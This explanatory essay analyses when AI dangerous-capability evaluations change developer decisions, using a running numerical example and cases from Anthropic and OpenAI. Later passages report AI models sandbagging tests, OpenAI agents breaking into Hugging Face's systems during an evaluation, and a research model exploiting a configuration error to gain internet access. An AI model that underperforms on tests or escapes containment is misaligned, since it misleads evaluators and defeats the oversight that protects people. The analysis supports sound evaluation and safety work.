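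In this two-state case, an option can be refining only if it is best when the model is certain to be harmless or certain to be dangerous. Suppose the developer could withhold the model and also warn hospitals and power companies that similar models are coming. If the warning lowers the payoff by 20 when the model is harmless and raises it by 60 when the model is dangerous, it is worth adding when the probability of danger is above 25%. At the 5% prior, the test with 20% false positives never raises the estimate that far, so it is still worth 57. A positive result from the test with 10% false positives raises the estimate to 29.6%, so the option to warn increases that test's value from 66.5 to 67. The warning never lowers a test's value because it works like the separate, added decision in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*.

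Removing options doesn't reliably make a test more valuable either. Whitmeyer proves that removing a useful option cannot make information more valuable for every prior and every test, unless none of the options that were worth choosing before remain. Removing the safeguard raises the test's value from 0 to 57 at a 5% prior but lowers it from 35.2 to 0 at a 20% prior.

### A safeguard cheap enough to use on every model

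Suppose a safeguard adds a loss of 1 and removes 99% of the harm. Releasing the model with the safeguard has an expected loss of 1 + 20p, which is lower than the expected loss from releasing it without the safeguard whenever p is above about 0.05%. It is also better than withholding the model at every probability, because the expected loss is 21 even if the model is certainly dangerous, and withholding it causes a loss of 100.

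If the developer uses this safeguard without testing, its expected loss is 1.2 at the 1% prior and 2 at the 5% prior. The test with 20% false positives never lowers the estimate below 0.25%, which is not low enough to justify skipping the safeguard, so the test is worth nothing at either prior. Even perfect information would be worth slightly less than 1, because it would only let the developer skip the safeguard on harmless models. The developer should put the safeguard on every model, as real developers already do with some protections, and spend nothing on using this evaluation to decide about release.

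The conclusion holds even if the safeguard is well short of perfect. At the 5% prior, a safeguard costing 1 would make the test worthless if it removed more than about 72% of the harm. At the 1% prior, 20% would be enough. But the developer needs to know that the safeguard works, so it may still have good reason to test the safeguard itself.

### What survives of the claim

The claim that coarse options waste much of the value of today's evaluations holds only under two conditions. The developer's estimate must start far enough from the existing thresholds that test results rarely move it across one, and the new option must create a threshold that results can move it across. Both conditions held at the 1% prior, but neither held at the 5% prior. There, the estimate started on a threshold, and adding the safeguard replaced that threshold with two that the test results could not move the estimate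 across.

An evaluation's value depends more on where the thresholds lie than on how many options there are. This table compares four sets of options at the 5% prior, using the test with 20% false positives. The adjustable filter can remove any share of the harm.

| Options | Loss without the test | Loss with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or withhold | 100 | 43 | 57 |
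| Release, safeguard or withhold | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Adjustable filter | 75 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Release, cheap safeguard or withhold | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The test is most valuable with the coarsest set of responses, but the developer's loss is also highest with that set. The adjustable filter, which has infinitely many settings, falls between the other sets on both the test's value and the developer's loss.

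People who want better response options can accept this argument, which is about evaluations and doesn't count against safeguards. But making evaluations useful is sometimes a bad reason to build finer options. The better reason to build a safeguard is that it reduces the total loss, which it may do by making an evaluation unnecessary.

### Would continuous options rescue the claim?

A defender of fine-grained options might reply that one fixed safeguard is still a coarse response, and that any informative test would have some value to a developer that could adjust its response smoothly.

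*Economics of Information Systems* (Marschak, 1969) gives a supporting example in which a farmer divides a field between a crop that does best in wet weather and one that does best in dry weather. With Marschak's figures, the best share of land for the wet-weather crop equals the probability of wet weather, so any forecast that changes the probability changes the planting.

But a test that always has some value may still have very little. If wet and dry weather are equally likely, Marschak's figures imply that a forecast right 60% of the time raises the farmer's expected harvest by 0.8%. A farmer who had to plant the whole field with one crop would gain 10% from the same forecast. Even with that gain, this farmer would harvest 12% less than the flexible farmer does without a forecast. Being able to divide the field in any proportion guarantees that the forecast has some value, but in this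 example it also removes most of that value.

Marschak offered the guarantee only as a conjecture, and he also attached two conditions to it. The range of actions must have no end points, and only two states of the world may matter. The adjustable filter has end points, since it cannot remove more than all of the harm. At a 40% prior, a negative result from the test with 20% false positives lowers the estimate only to 14%. The filter should still run at full strength at that estimate, so the test is worthless. With more than two states, a test can provide information that doesn't affect the decision. If a filter works equally well against biological and cyber attacks, learning which of the two a model could assist will not change the setting, provided that the total expected harm stays the same.

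Adjusting a response also costs something, like the fee in De Lara and Gossner's insurance example. If each new setting of the filter cost $100,000 to check and deploy, the feeble test would lose its $41,000 of value at the 1% prior, because the developer should leave the filter alone whatever the result. A written policy with three levels of response has the same effect, even if the underlying classifier has a continuous cutoff. Some choices, such as whether to publish a model's weights, have no middle setting.

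## How far AI evaluations move an estimate of risk

Another assumption behind the argument for fine-grained options is that an AI evaluation seldom moves the risk estimate across a threshold. Whether it does depends on how strong the evidence is as well as where the thresholds are.

The likelihood ratio measures how far an evaluation result should move an estimate of risk. It is the probability of getting that result from a dangerous model divided by the probability of getting it from a harmless one. Multiplying the prior odds of danger by this ratio gives the posterior odds.

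In the running example, a developer that can only release or withhold the model needs a result with a ratio above about 5.2 to raise its estimate from 1% to above 5%. A developer that also has the fixed safeguard could leave the safeguard off if the ratio is below about 0.62, and should withhold the model if the ratio is above about 29.

Several weaker results can together provide strong evidence if they are independent. But METR notes that scores on many benchmarks appear highly correlated, even across different domains, so a second benchmark may add much less evidence than the first.

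### Where the evidence weakens

No test measures the probability of a catastrophe directly. To estimate it from a test score, an analyst has to judge whether the testers saw the model's best performance, how much the model would help a real attacker, how many people would attempt an attack, and how much damage they would do.

Each inference, from test result to ability and from ability to danger, weakens the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of dangerous models can help a novice in the laboratory, and so can 30% of harmless models. Those models are harmless because nobody capable would misuse them or because some other obstacle would stop the attack. Learning for certain that a model can help would then raise the estimated probability that it is dangerous from 1% to 2.9%, a likelihood ratio of 3. If a test detects this ability 80% of the time and wrongly reports it 20% of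 the time, a positive result has a ratio of only 1.9. A better test could raise the ratio to at most 3, because the remaining uncertainty is about people and obstacles that the test doesn't measure.

Test results can depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in an early benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A low score may therefore only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

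There is very little evidence about the number of attackers. Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) says that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Those are only the cases that one company noticed and chose to publish, and they don't show what the scientists intended.

### What uplift trials have found

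The step from a score to real help is the one researchers can study by experiment. Uplift is what a person gains from using a model, compared with the tools already available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. It also proposes testing the model alone, to show whether the people add anything.

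The gains are large on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison, they also did better than experts who had used the internet but no AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting as much from the models as they could have.

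The laboratory trial of 153 novices was a much harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in which participants were given goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included irrelevant materials. The group with models did no better at completing the whole workflow, but got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold uplift for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

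Whether that is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that should count as a safety concern. The trial makes a gain of that size unlikely but cannot exclude a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend setting such a limit in advance and testing whether the effect falls below it, because a study may find no significant effect simply because it was too small.

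The trial's result may also be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations from the cloning task, which required assembling pieces of DNA. Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 requested materials, but only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Models had frequently given incorrect advice, so some of the failures that looked like a lack of practical skill were failures of the models. By 2026, newer models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

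Trials of this kind are slow compared with the pace of releases. METR reports that this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial ran. METR suggests running such trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests done before each release. It limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, because a trial may show, after a model is already in use, that its safeguards need strengthening.

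### How far forecasters changed their estimates

Two surveys asked people to turn such results into a probability of harm. The earlier one, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records on general questions. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change under 13 scenarios for AI capabilities.

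The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

The other survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, followed the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters and experts before the results were known and 65 of them again afterwards. Their question about outbreak risk also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median respondent had expected 27% of novices with models to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. After learning this, 26 people lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

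The trial was very strong evidence about laboratory skill. Four successes among 77 people are about 48,000 times as likely if the true success rate is 6% as if it is 25%. Yet the median odds of an outbreak fell by only a third, partly because the estimate includes laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, which no evaluation of a model can rule out.

This table shows the changes in the median estimates as changes in the odds, and how the same changes would affect the 1% estimate in the running example. Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine the results in the two middle rows.

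| Evidence | Median estimate before and after | Odds multiplied by | A 1% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best virology team on a test | 0.3% to 1.5% | 5.1 | 4.9% |
| Half of novices complete the laboratory tasks | 0.3% to 1.3% | 4.4 | 4.2% |
| 25% of novices succeed with a model and 5% without | 0.3% to 0.7% | 2.3 | 2.3% |
| The trial's actual result | 0.3% to 0.2% | 0.67 | 0.67% |

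None of these results would raise the developer's estimate above 5%. A developer with the fixed safeguard would still use it, because it is the best choice for any estimate from 0.625% to 22.5%. A developer with the adjustable filter would adjust it after any of the four results, removing between 7% and 49% of the harm instead of 10%.

The comparison is rough because these forecasts are about the whole world, not one model, and the medians are rounded. With rounding, a rise from 0.3% to 1.5% could be an increase by a factor of anywhere from about 4 to 6. The near misses at 4.9% and 0.67% therefore mean little. More importantly, even the strongest of these results multiplies the odds by only about five.

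People disagreed by far more than that. Before the trial's results came out, the middle half of the estimates in Parry and colleagues' survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was notably narrower in the second survey, after people had seen the results and each other's forecasts. Even so, choosing a different expert could change a decision-maker's estimate more than running another test.

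### Which decisions the difference would change

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Whether it should change a decision depends on which responses are available and what they cost.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% assuming that developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), and that the law required companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders.

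Suppose an epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people and a government values each life at $1 million, the figure used for L'Aquila. The measures then prevent 850 expected deaths a year and are worth $850 million. Without the new capability, they could remove at most the original 0.3% risk, so they would be worth no more than $300 million. Learning that AI has the capability therefore changes the decision if the measures cost $500 million a year, but not if they cost $2 billion. At $10 million per life, the measures would be worth $8.5 billion with the capability and at most $3 billion without it, so the government should introduce the $2 billion package if the capability is present.

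The same forecast is of little help in deciding whether one company should withhold one model, because withholding it would remove the extra risk only if no rival offered a comparable model. Once o3 had matched the virologists, the same result from a later model added little new information.

The estimate with safeguards also assumes that the safeguards work and are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A forecast that assumed complete coverage would have been too optimistic, although this doesn't show that anyone misused the platforms.

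### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

If estimates of harm are this uncertain, a developer might prefer to base its rules on what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue for combining such rules with risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. American aviation rules, for example, allow no more than one failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours.

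Koessler and colleagues propose that an AI company first choose a risk threshold, then model how an AI's abilities could lead to harm. The company would find the level of ability at which the risk exceeds that threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back below. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when a new model arrives. The biological forecasts could be used this way. The estimated risk is 1.5% a year if AI matches the best virologists, so that ability would call for safeguards under a hypothetical risk threshold of 1% a year, but not under one of 2%.

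The argument for starting from risk is that it gives a reason for the capability threshold, makes it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing how much a delay would cost, and allows safeguards to change as researchers learn what works. But AI risk estimates are highly unreliable, and a strict limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve.

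A risk threshold, a fixed limit on acceptable risk, is also different from a threshold probability. Adding the safeguard in the running example replaced the 5% threshold probability with two others, but it would not have changed a risk threshold. A developer could use a risk threshold to determine that it must act, but not which response was best.

Since 2024, researchers have started to build the kind of risk model this approach requires. For nine types of AI-assisted cyber attack, they estimate the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage each success causes. Cybersecurity experts estimate how the chance of success at each step of an attack would change if the attacker had an AI model that could solve benchmark problems of a given difficulty.

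Critics object that the models treat these quantities as independent, although they affect one another. A profitable method attracts more attackers, for example, and heavy losses lead defenders to improve. An expert asked directly for the total damage could allow for such effects. The researchers reply that narrow questions are easier to answer and that a model with explicit parts shows where people disagree. The first large probabilistic study of nuclear reactor accidents, published in 1975, is a precedent. The American regulator partly rejected it, but the study had correctly drawn attention to minor faults that could combine into a serious accident.

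### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic had to act on inconclusive evidence. Its policy linked levels of model ability to sets of protections. The next level, ASL-3, concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy required ASL-3 protections if a model reached that threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it.

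Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need stricter safeguards, but it could no longer conclude this for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's system card lists at least ten kinds of biological evaluation, including a trial in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days, with either basic internet resources or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and the samples as extremely small.

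Epoch AI, a research organisation, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic released the model with classifiers that block a narrow class of weapons-related content, and with stronger security for its weights. It said at the time that it had not determined whether the model needed these protections, and that it might remove them if further tests were reassuring.

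More than nine months later, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort, including a well-resourced randomised trial whose results were not yet published. It also had not found a way to show that the risk was low.

An estimate can stay in this gap for a long time, even if testing keeps producing informative results. Suppose a developer with the fixed safeguard puts the risk at 5%. A result three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one would raise the estimate to 13.6%, and a result three times as likely from a harmless model would lower it to 1.7%. The safeguard is the best response in both cases, so neither result would give the developer a reason to change course.

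The ASL-3 decision still counts against the premise that evaluations seldom change anything. Anthropic found the test results reassuring for one model but not for the next, and it added safeguards. It could act on weak evidence because the response was limited. If its only alternative to an ordinary release had been to withhold the model, acting on the same evidence would have been much harder. The case therefore supports the modest version of the claim about fine-grained options. However, Anthropic also wanted practice with the protections before they became necessary, which would have been a reason to introduce them whatever the tests found.

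Anthropic later stopped waiting for proof that its models could give novices significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to do so. Anthropic now concentrates on assessing whether a model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work.

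A developer may still judge a risk to be low after a model crosses a threshold set in advance. In Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model being equivalent to an entry-level researcher. It still judged the risk of catastrophe from automated research to be very low, partly because none of the 16 staff members it surveyed thought the model could soon replace such a researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Letting other evidence outweigh a threshold may be sensible, but it also leaves room for pressure on the evaluators.

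### Rare failures and recognised tests

Some failures are too rare to appear in testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that complies with a dangerous request once in a hundred million prompts. A test with a million prompts would probably miss this, but ten billion uses would produce about a hundred such failures.

A method that Jones and colleagues published in 2025 tries to forecast them. Testers give each prompt a risk score that measures how close the model came to failing, such as the probability of a harmful answer. If S(τ) is the share of prompts with a score above τ, the method assumes that for high scores

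log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

The testers fit this line to the highest scores they observed and extend it to rarer prompts. With a million test prompts and ten billion uses, they have to extend it from about 14 to 23 on the −log S scale.

The forecast fails if the line bends beyond the tested range, or if real users send a rare kind of prompt missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word as the risk score. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models. They therefore trained models to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced its squared error by a factor of about 60 in an artificial password game and 14 in a simple simulated world. The method helps extend test results to ordinary use, but attackers are a harder case because they search for prompts that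 work instead of sending a random sample.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, for example by deliberately doing badly, which is called sandbagging. Sandbagging weakens a test most when the dangerous models do it. A positive result from the better test in the running example has a likelihood ratio of 8. If half of the dangerous models it would have caught hid their abilities, the ratio would fall to 4. A positive result would then raise the estimate from 1% to only 3.9%, and the test, which was worth $5.3 million to a developer with two options, would be worth nothing.

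Nobody knows how close this is to the real situation. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic found no clear evidence of sandbagging in a version of Claude that it uses for dangerous capability evaluations, and judged sandbagging very unlikely. But it acknowledged that sandbagging is difficult to test for directly in many domains, and that the model could probably identify some test scenarios.

### Evaluations that gave a clear answer

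Some results have been much more informative than this. Until recently, AI models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, and METR notes that companies could use this to help rule out risks. A developer with the fixed safeguard needs only a likelihood ratio below 0.62 to leave it off, and a low score on an easy exam could plausibly provide that. Once models overtook the experts, their scores on these exams could no longer help rule out risks, though a high score did not prove that a model was dangerous.

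In cybersecurity, a positive result can be close to conclusive about ability. Two OpenAI models broke into AISI's harder simulated network, which showed their ability to carry out an attack more directly than a score on written questions would. They also did clearly better on the test than their predecessor. A developer can respond to such a result with a staged or restricted release.

Cyber attacks also need fewer additional steps to cause harm, because many criminals already attack computer networks and they need no laboratory. In the earlier invented example, suppose that 90% of dangerous models have the tested ability but only 10% of harmless ones do. Establishing that a model has the ability then gives a likelihood ratio of 9. This raises the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 1% to 8.3%, which is enough to change even a choice between releasing and withholding it.

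The 10% is the weakest assumption and may be too low. A simulated network has no security staff who learn from the attack, and defenders can use the same model to find and repair their own flaws, so a model can have the ability and still be harmless. If 30% of harmless models had the ability, the ratio would again be 3, and the estimate would rise only to 2.9%, no matter how convincingly the model had broken in.

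## Which responses AI developers can choose from, and what evaluations have changed

A cyber evaluation that raises the estimated risk from 1% to between 2.9% and 8.3% is most useful to a developer that has a response suited to that range. The largest developers' written policies contain only a few levels of response. But in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose among many more responses, because their policies set a goal for each level and leave the choice of safeguards open.

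### What the policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability that require the company to act, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with High capability before deploying it. If a model under development reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must also reduce the risks of developing it, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

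OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law, adds a rule against deploying a model when the risk that remains after safeguards is too high. OpenAI must first add more protection. The framework quantifies the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, but its account of how OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk includes no maximum probability.

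Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds:

| If a model could | Anthropic plans to |
|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons | maintain classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continual checks for jailbreaks, and security for the weights |
| replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection |
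| carry out sabotage where people rely on it heavily | report on its abilities, its behaviour and how the company monitors it |
| automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | log and analyse all critical development work, pursue much stronger security, and have outsiders review its risk reports |

Each of these plans offers more options than releasing or withholding a model, and most can vary in strength. But a capability evaluation only shows which row applies. How strict the classifiers should be depends on tests of the classifiers themselves. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections would then be enough. Leaving these details open allows finer responses, but it loses some of the benefit that Gekker and colleagues hoped to get from fixing a threshold before seeing the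 score.

Google DeepMind's approach, as Shah and colleagues described it in 2025, has a similar structure. A model that reaches a threshold needs safeguards, and the company then tests how strong they are.

A developer also needs a response for when it cannot protect a dangerous model in time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development in that situation. Anthropic has since firmly committed to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model.

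### Mythos Preview and its vetted users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than its earlier models at finding security flaws. Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) that the company initially considered models of this class too dangerous to release. It gave access only to partners in Project Glasswing, which let security professionals use the model to strengthen their defences.

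Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards sufficient, so general release with safeguards was not yet a realistic option. If the company could only have released or withheld the model, it would have had to either make it available to attackers or keep it from defenders. Vetted access kept part of the benefit at much less risk. Anthropic could also adjust that access, and it later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

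The evaluation results mattered here. If the model had been no better at hacking than the Opus models that Anthropic sells to the public, the company would have had little reason to restrict it. A somewhat stronger result would probably have changed nothing, because access was already limited to a handful of organisations.

### One model released as two products

On 9 June, less than three months later, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. When its classifiers detected certain requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, they passed the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and went to users who already had access to Mythos Preview.

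Anthropic's view of the danger had not changed since April. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Fortune that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had more confidence in the safeguards. In the weeks before the release, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that no tester found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of the blocked abilities. An easy universal jailbreak would have given Anthropic a strong reason to keep the model restricted to its partners. The capability evaluations had shown that the model needed safeguards, and Anthropic released it to the public because of how those safeguards performed in testing.

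In early data, no requests went to the weaker model in at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions, so the safeguards had very little effect on most users. The effect also appears small for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a later pair of products from one model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards. But averages like these don't show which users are most affected. A programmer might notice nothing even if a biologist lost access to the stronger model in nearly every session.

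Splitting the product also changed what the developer has to estimate. Deciding whether to release a model requires the probability that the model is dangerous, while deciding whether to block a request requires the probability that the request is part of an attack. Fable 5's classifiers make blocking decisions constantly, so Anthropic has a large number of comparable cases, which it doesn't have for release decisions. Net benefit and decision curves are therefore much easier to apply to blocking, although Anthropic still seldom learns what a user intended.

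### The biology safeguards on Fable 5

Anthropic's tests showed that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. In response, the company launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. The company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

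People asking what their lab results meant, students learning biology and doctors with clinical questions all got answers from a weaker model. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related handovers to the weaker model (by then Opus 5) by about 85%.

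Anthropic did not publish a miss rate. It reports checking that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but that doesn't rule out that it misses more than the old one. The 85% figure is not a false positive rate either, because it doesn't show what share of harmless requests the classifier blocked.

The missing number matters because a developer can cut false positives in two ways. It can build a classifier that separates harmless from harmful requests more accurately, so that fewer harmless requests are blocked and no more harmful ones are missed. Or it can use the same classifier with a looser cutoff, which lets more of both through. Anthropic mostly describes a better classifier, one that has learned subtler distinctions, but it also moved the boundary by shrinking a safety margin of requests that were very likely benign.

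Suppose, with invented figures, that the old classifier diverted 100,000 requests, ten of them from people planning an attack, and the new one diverts 15,000. If the new one still catches all ten, the update has no downside. If it catches nine, Anthropic avoids diverting about 85,000 harmless requests but misses one attacker. That is worthwhile only if missing such a request is less than about 85,000 times as bad as diverting a harmless one. Most harmful requests lead to nothing, but missing one that led to an epidemic would be far more than 85,000 times as bad.

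Requests from professional biologists are harder to allow. Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic does not consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. A vaccine laboratory and an attacker may send identical requests for help growing it, and a classifier that uses only the request cannot distinguish the two senders.

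A different evaluation result could have changed the response in this case too. Passing requests to Opus 4.8 is useful only if it is less helpful to an attacker than Fable 5, so diverting those requests would have achieved nothing if Fable 5 had been no better at biology. But Anthropic would probably have used the same broad block whether Fable 5 was slightly better or much better, because it did not yet have a narrower block that it trusted.

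### Verifying the user instead of the request

Anthropic now runs verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for abilities that it blocks for everyone else. These programmes change both the estimated chance that a request is harmful and the threshold above which the developer should block it. Suppose that a harmful answer would be a million times as bad as refusing an anonymous member of the public. The developer should then block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, so it should block one with a one-in-100,000 chance. Refusing a verified vaccine researcher might be ten times as bad, which raises the threshold to one in 100,000, and the chance of harm might be only one in ten million. The developer should then allow the same request.

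OpenAI also applies the idea in reverse. Its models refuse a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that it considers higher-risk.

Capability evaluations still help developers decide which models need a vetted-access programme. Claude Opus 5.5, tested without safeguards, outscored Mythos 5.1 on two cybersecurity benchmarks and one protein design benchmark. On one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations, and it also requires security teams to apply for the advanced cyber abilities of Opus 5.5. A rule that restricted only Mythos by name would have left the higher-scoring model's cyber abilities open to everyone.

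A vetting programme can admit an impostor or turn away a small hospital that cannot prove what it does, and an honest organisation may employ a dishonest person. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default to monitor safety. This adds a check after vetting but deters customers with confidential data.

### Planning as though every model were dangerous

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity capability. This is close to applying safeguards to every model regardless of test results, which makes sense if no result would justify leaving them off. In February 2026, the company deployed the first model that it treated as High, and it has strengthened the cyber safeguards with each launch since.

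OpenAI's governance framework has a similar rule for single models. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as if it had. Anthropic did this when it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. If a model was in fact below the threshold, its users bear the burden of protections it did not need. That burden is probably temporary, since a next-generation model is likely to cross the threshold anyway.

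If a developer puts High-level safeguards on every model, an evaluation of whether a model has High capability can no longer change whether the model gets them. An evaluation of whether it has Critical capability can still change what the developer does. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. It tightened security, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standards.

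In further tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to turn known flaws into working attacks. The known flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concludes that the model is Critical.

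Comparing Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggests that the evaluations changed OpenAI's response. OpenAI had rated Sol only High and had not required these protections while developing it. With Astra, it delayed the release, trained the model to refuse more reliably, and planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders. During the weeks of testing after 7 August, OpenAI was already responding as though Astra might be Critical, so confirming this rating changed the response less than ruling it out would have.

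The more targeted response also had drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the restrictions to prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to repair their own systems. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

### OpenAI's training pauses

Pausing training is a much coarser response. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, as is usual in such tests. After the break-in, it stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest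 models it planned to deploy.

OpenAI soon replaced the general stop with narrower ones. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff checked each kind of work separately, gave priority to research on safety and alignment, and continued with smaller training runs. The largest planned run did not restart until 28 August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

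Containment failures were the main trigger for these pauses, although the preliminary results on Astra made the first one more urgent. An actual break-in is far stronger evidence than a test score, and strong enough to justify an expensive response. A company whose only response was to stop all its training would find it hard to justify acting on weaker evidence.

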